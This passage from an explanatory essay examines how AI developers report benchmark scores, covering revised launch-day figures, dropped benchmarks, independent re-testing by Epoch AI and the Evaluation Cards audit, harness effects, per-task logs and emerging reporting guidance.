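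| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
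| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

For part of the launch day, the changes made Astra look better. Its reported rate of false statements halved, and its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6. But five of the eight figures later returned to their original values. Of the three lasting changes, one raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and the other two raised scores for Anthropic's models by 1.5 and 1.9 points. The changes therefore look more like the result of confusion than a successful attempt to improve Astra's standing.

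OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance". This explanation is too general to account for specific changes, such as the ten-point drop and recovery in a competitor's score.

OpenAI did give a reason for one figure, Sol's score on 20 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. At first it said it might restore the 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In a footnote to the later version, it instead calls the 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which it says customers would not face, and gives 11.5% as the score at similar settings when the model hit fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is about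 seven times the lower figure but only 3.4 times the higher one, so the improvement looks much larger to readers who skip the footnote.

An embargoed draft had also listed Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, its score at max effort. The published announcement listed 99.9%, its score at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have chosen to report the best setting.

Forlini quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who suggested that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and keep the better results. They also complained that Astra's system card, the technical document released with the model, did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody can judge the change from 4.2% to 2%. In a test of 500 items, errors would have fallen from 21 to 10, but in a test of 50, they would have fallen from two to one.

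Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, on the other hand, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, because the model, its settings and the grading may still be changing. He wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revised a score. OpenAI has sometimes done this. On the day it released o3, it updated two of the model's results and explained that the original tests had been run without a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a 22 September correction to Astra's HealthBench results, which a misconfiguration had affected. The log doesn't include the old values, so readers need an archived copy to see whether the scores rose or fell.

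### Benchmarks that disappear

A developer that reports every task, crash and setting can still choose which benchmarks to publish. Suppose two models are equally good and each scores higher on 10 of 20 benchmarks. If each developer publishes only the 10 on which its own model leads, both announcements will show their own model ahead on every benchmark, and every number will be correct.

Comparing a developer's successive announcements can reveal missing benchmarks. The detailed tables in OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement for developers have 29 rows of results. In the tables for Astra, 13 months later, only GPQA Diamond appears again under the same name with no obvious change of rule. Four more rows have successors that are not directly comparable. For example, the GPT-5 announcement gave scores on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and Astra's table gives them with tools. The other 24 rows, which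 cover subjects such as video, customer service and following instructions, have no counterpart.

Most of these omissions could have innocent explanations. GPT-5 had already scored 99.0% on one test of following instructions and 96.7% on one customer-service test, which left little room to show progress. OpenAI may have replaced other benchmarks with harder ones, or reported the missing results in the system card or another document. OpenAI also released several models between GPT-5 and Astra, so comparing each announcement with the previous one would show more precisely when a benchmark disappeared.

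OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified and gave its reason in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning models had probably seen some of its problems or solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A developer whose model scored badly could give the same reason, so an outside result is useful. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, third behind Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, so OpenAI was evidently not hiding a poor score for Sol. Vals AI has itself stopped running new models on the benchmark because the best scores are so close to the maximum.

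Dropping a benchmark is more suspicious when scores on it still have plenty of room to improve. GPT-5 scored 62.6% on the airline part of τ²-bench, below its predecessor o3's 64.8%, and 65.7% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about images. Neither test appears in Astra's tables. An outsider with a limited budget would learn more by running Astra on these than on a test where GPT-5 had already scored 99%. If Astra improved much less on the dropped benchmarks than on the published ones, that would be evidence of selective reporting, though a benchmark with many faulty tasks could produce the same pattern.

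Developers do publish some unflattering results. OpenAI included the airline score on which GPT-5 trailed o3. It also showed Astra behind Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, by 57.2% to 65.0%, and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent tester, by 61.2 to 65.7. OpenAI therefore probably doesn't remove every benchmark on which its newest model loses, but it could still favor those on which the model does well.

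Empty cells in a table matter as much as missing rows. OpenAI gives no score for Sol on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, so readers cannot tell from the table how much Astra improved on Sol, its predecessor. OpenAI also left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. This is fair if the aim is to measure what the models know about biology, but a biologist who plans to use Fable for such questions would want refusals counted as failures.

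These comparisons can reveal a missing benchmark only if the developer once reported it or its competitors still do. If OpenAI or Anthropic tries a new benchmark privately and never mentions it, no earlier table will include it. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 private versions because the tests ran on a public website, where anyone could ask an unnamed model who had made it.

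## Independent checks and common reporting rules

Outsiders can't count the benchmarks that a developer never mentions, but anyone who has the model and the tasks can check a published score by running the test again. Like an infantryman who saw an aeroplane crash, the tester provides independent evidence for a claim, but the tester can also repeat the event. Few scores are checked this way, and how closely the new results match the published ones depends a good deal on the benchmark.

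### The Evaluation Cards audit

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) had collected about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations by June 2026, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. A program matched different names for the same model and sorted the results by model, benchmark and metric (the scoring rule).

They then looked for the settings someone else would need to repeat each test. For ordinary benchmarks they required only the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the maximum output length. For agents they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and no agent result came with a plan or limits. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records contained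 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records contained none.

The collected record can lack a setting that the developer published elsewhere, so 96.5% may overstate how much developers conceal. But the list of settings omits the random seed and the hardware, so a result with every listed setting recorded might still be hard to reproduce.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, and that party was often not the developer. Of the 401 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, 95.5% had scores only from outsiders. The developer was the sole source most often on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and hardly ever on safety benchmarks (0.8%). The collection also has gaps. It lists FrontierMath as a benchmark on which only OpenAI had reported a score for GPT-5, but Epoch AI runs its own FrontierMath tests.

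When several parties had reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark, Reuel and colleagues called the scores divergent if they differed by more than 5% of the metric's scale, which is five points on a scale of 0 to 100. They give two rates of divergence, and the counts in the first row below are calculated from their percentages.

| Base | Number | Divergent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
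| Pairs of model and benchmark with several reporting parties | about 900 | about 65 | 7.2% |
| Groups in which several organisations scored the same metric | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

Two organisations can report scores for the same model and benchmark that are not comparable, for instance if one covers the whole benchmark and the other only part of it. The 7.2% figure evidently includes such pairs as agreements. Since there are only 181 comparable groups, at least 700 of the 900 pairs must not be comparable. The 51.9% figure excludes these pairs, so it better measures how often comparable scores disagree.

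It may be somewhat high, because one odd test can produce several divergent metrics. The 94 divergent groups come from about 65 pairs, and the other 87 groups come from at most 87 more. So at least 43% of the pairs with anything to compare diverged (about 65 of at most 152).

Both rates depend on the fixed threshold, which does not account for chance. Suppose two testers each run the same model once on the same questions, and the model has an even chance of answering each one correctly.

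| Questions | Chance that the two scores differ by more than five points |
|---|---|
| 30 | 70% |
| 200 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | practically none |

This is the noisiest case, and real models are more consistent. But the threshold will flag meaningless differences on a short benchmark, and on a very long one it will miss a four-point gap that is very unlikely to be chance. It also applies to the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which is more likely to exceed it when many organisations test the same model.

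Some divergent scores may come from different models. In the audit's MMLU-Pro example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the 41-point gap seems more likely to come from testing two sizes than from testing one size in two ways. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, which Reuel and colleagues attribute to differences in set-up. The 51.9% is therefore decent evidence of how often readers will find different numbers for the same entry, but it doesn't reliably show how often somebody tested badly.

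Developers seldom make scores comparable by testing their competitors' models themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In eight of them, the developers reran the rival models under one set-up, and in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 reports included a test by a third party. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run another company's model, but readers then can't tell whether a gap in scores comes from the models or from the tests.

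### Epoch AI's test of self-reported scores

Epoch AI got a more reassuring result when it compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. It took one model from each of eight developers, in each case the best one it had tested, from those released between 2023 and 2025. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. For each model it calculated

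z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error

and looked for values beyond 1.96 in either direction, the usual 5% level of significance. The last column below shows how large a gap would have had to be to count.

| Model | Developer | Epoch AI | Gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
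| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the gaps is significant or would exceed the audit's five-point threshold. Epoch AI suggests that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

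However, the test would probably have missed a three-point overstatement in any of these scores. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the pattern may well be luck. But an average inflation of a point or two fits the data about as well as no inflation.

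The test could also have been more sensitive. Epoch AI's standard errors are two to three points mainly because they allow for the choice of questions. That is right for predicting how a model would do on new questions of the same kind, but here both sides used the same 198, so only the noise between runs matters. With Epoch AI's usual 16 runs, that noise contributes at most 0.9 points to the standard error. If the developers had also averaged 16 runs, gaps of about 2.5 points or more would have been significant, including those for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. Few developers say how many runs they averaged, so nobody can do this calculation properly.

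A bigger limitation is the choice of models and benchmark. The sample left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was not Anthropic's best model, but Epoch AI's and Anthropic's scores for it on the same benchmark, GPQA Diamond, differed by ten points. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so the harness does little, and Grok 4's two scores on it are half a point apart. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Zhang, Xu and colleagues list Grok 4 at 58.6% in a standard harness and at 72% to 75% in xAI's own.

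### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester was over Epoch AI's benchmark, FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or more computing power. It also suggested that the choice of problems might have mattered, since OpenAI's score came from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a set of 290. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, so the two tests did not use quite the same model.

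The change of problems can't be the whole explanation if the larger set contained the smaller one, because the 45 or so problems that o3 solved in December would have given it 15.5% of 290 even if it had failed every new one. Errors in the benchmark are also an unlikely cause. Epoch AI now puts the error rate of FrontierMath's first version at 43% in the three easier tiers, but faulty problems would have lowered both scores. The difference could still come from the harness, the computing power or the version of the model, without anyone having reported a false number. OpenAI could have described all three when it announced the score.

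### One harness for every model

The most direct remedy is for one tester to run every model in the same harness, as Epoch AI recommends and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does for agents. Differences between harnesses then can't explain a gap between two models. Those differences can be considerable even for GPQA Diamond, one of the simplest benchmarks. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running it and found that they word the question differently, that some add standing instructions, and that their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

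A shared harness doesn't guarantee that every model is tested fairly. Outside testers often reach downloadable models through a hosting company, and Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, returned empty ones or allowed less output than they advertised. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high. Hosts also handled a newly released model noticeably worse than an established one, which is a problem because new models are the ones people most want tested. When an independent score is lower than the developer's, the error may be in the independent test.

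The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's full set of tests costs more than $47,000 to run, according to Hardy and colleagues. They estimate that spreading tasks more evenly across the benchmarks would give about the same reliability for $19,000.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a shared harness as one valid method but object that any harness suits some models better than others. They also doubt that one will become universal, since companies compete on their harnesses and so have reason to keep them different. But Epoch AI warns that a tester who adapts the harness to each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark.

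A shared counting rule can still be a bad measure. The American air service of 1918 had adopted the generous French rule, which put American airmen on the same footing but nearly doubled the count of targets. A recount could correct that, but there is nothing to recount when a poor harness lowers every model's score.

### Several harnesses for every model

Hardy and colleagues recommend running the same models in several harnesses if the aim is to rank the models themselves. ARC Prize's separate columns for its two harnesses are a small version of this. The advantage over adding more tasks is clear from the highest reliability a ranking can reach with unlimited tasks,

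limit = M / (M + I/h)

where M and I are again the variances from lasting differences between models and from the interaction between model and harness, and h is the number of harnesses. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by at most 0.10, and that only two benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, could pass 0.75 that way.

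Solving the same formula for I and then for h gives the number of harnesses a tester would need. On Online-Mind2Web, where the limit is only 0.153, reaching 0.75 would take at least 17. This estimate is very rough because only two harnesses have results on that benchmark, but it suggests that adding a third or fourth would still leave the ranking unreliable. In such a case, ranking complete products instead is probably wiser.

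Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a less demanding minimum, which is to test two models in two harnesses and hold everything else constant. The tester would report how much the scores vary with the model and with the harness, and how often the models swap ranks. They concede that there is no agreed measure of how different two harnesses are. Without one, a developer who wanted to show that the harness hardly mattered could choose two that were nearly the same.

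### Disclosure of settings

Publishing the settings takes far less work than repeating the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card". It would describe where the agent runs and on what budget, which tools it has, what the harness keeps in the model's context, when it retries, what it logs, how it checks the work, and which actions need permission. They do not ask anyone to use a particular harness.

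Evaluation Cards cover more, with 28 fields for each benchmark. Reuel and colleagues think earlier documentation schemes failed partly because people had to fill in the forms by hand, so their software takes what it can from existing records. It warns readers when scores for the same model diverge and lists the settings that differed. So far, the median benchmark has 10.7% of its fields filled in, and none has a link to a plan registered before the test.

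A completed card doesn't prove that a test is good. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present it as proof, so they give no grades. Disclosure also doesn't let readers adjust scores for different test conditions. A reader who learns that one model had a million tokens and another three million knows that the scores aren't comparable, but not what either model would have scored with the other's allowance. And a developer can disclose only what it knows. A tester using the host that dropped the reasoning setting would have reported the setting as "high" in good faith.

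### Results for each task

Logs that show which tasks a model solved can fix more comparability problems than any card can. Outsiders can use them to recount a score under another rule and to compare models more precisely. Suppose model A solves 160 of 200 tasks and model B solves 150. From the totals alone, A's lead of five percentage points has a standard error of 4.2 points and could easily be chance. The logs might show the following.

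| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved | 148 | 12 |
| A failed | 2 | 38 |

The models differ on only 14 tasks, and A won 12 of them. Fourteen flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 1.3% of the time, so A's lead on these tasks is probably real.

Hardy and colleagues could study the reliability of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard only because it releases a result for every task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar approach to ordinary benchmarks in its report AI 800-3. NIST applied statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and found that in many cases the statistical models measured the uncertainty of a score more precisely than current techniques.

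The main objection to publishing full logs is that they reveal the questions, which later models may then see in training. Epoch AI withholds most of its FrontierMath logs, and according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has begun a programme that depends on keeping its test data from the models. A tester could instead publish a numbered list of passes and failures without the questions. Readers could use that list to make the comparison above and, if it covered several attempts at each question, to calculate pass@k, but they could not mark the answers again.

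### One scale for many benchmarks

Two models may have no benchmark in common, especially if their developers chose different ones to publish. A statistical index can still compare them by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. In the usual form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the model's ability, d the benchmark's difficulty, and s how sharply scores rise with ability. Take an easy benchmark with d = 0 and a hard one with d = 2, both with s = 1. A model that scores 50% on the hard one has an ability of 2 and should score about 88% on the easy one. A model that scores 73% on the easy one has an ability of 1, so it ranks lower even though it never took the hard one. The calculation works only if enough other models have taken both.

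The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took 32 from outside leaderboards, and relied on developers' own scores for 14, most of them older tests. Epoch AI first adjusts the scores for guessing, so that on a test with four options, 25% counts as zero and 70% counts as 60%. It also adjusts for known errors in a benchmark and drops any model with fewer than four scores.

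The index makes it harder for a developer to look good by publishing only its best benchmark results, because outside scores count too. Flaws in the underlying scores still affect the index. If a model has results at several effort settings or from several hosts, Epoch AI keeps the highest for each benchmark to capture the most the model can do, so a model with many results has more chances of a lucky one. A single number also can't show that one model is better at mathematics and another at office work.

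Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubt that combining benchmarks helps at all, because each benchmark has its own harness and they see no reason for the effects to cancel out. Hardy and colleagues found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the estimated reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The two positions are compatible, because pooling averages out a model's luck with particular benchmarks, but a model that suits one harness keeps its advantage if that harness runs most of them, as on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

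Adjusting for harness and benchmark also seems to predict model rankings better than a plain average does. Hardy and colleagues compared both with rankings on four benchmarks outside their data. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.79 for the adjusted estimates and 0.46 for the plain averages. Each comparison covered only six to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

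### Official guidance and legal duties

In the United States, guidance on benchmark reporting is voluntary and apparently still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report results. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), also from NIST, has since opened a draft on another subject for comments until 22 February 2027.

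*NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton response to AI 800-2, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective of evaluation. That would be useful, since an average score does not show how consistent a model is.

NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, completed its own guidance in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover evaluations of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. The choice of harness matters most for agents, but for harness design and similar questions the guidance refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2, an American draft.

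Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a new model and what the results were, and to give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. But the Act does not require developers to publish the documents, and it does not prescribe how many attempts a score may use, which harness the model runs in, or what happens to a run that crashes.
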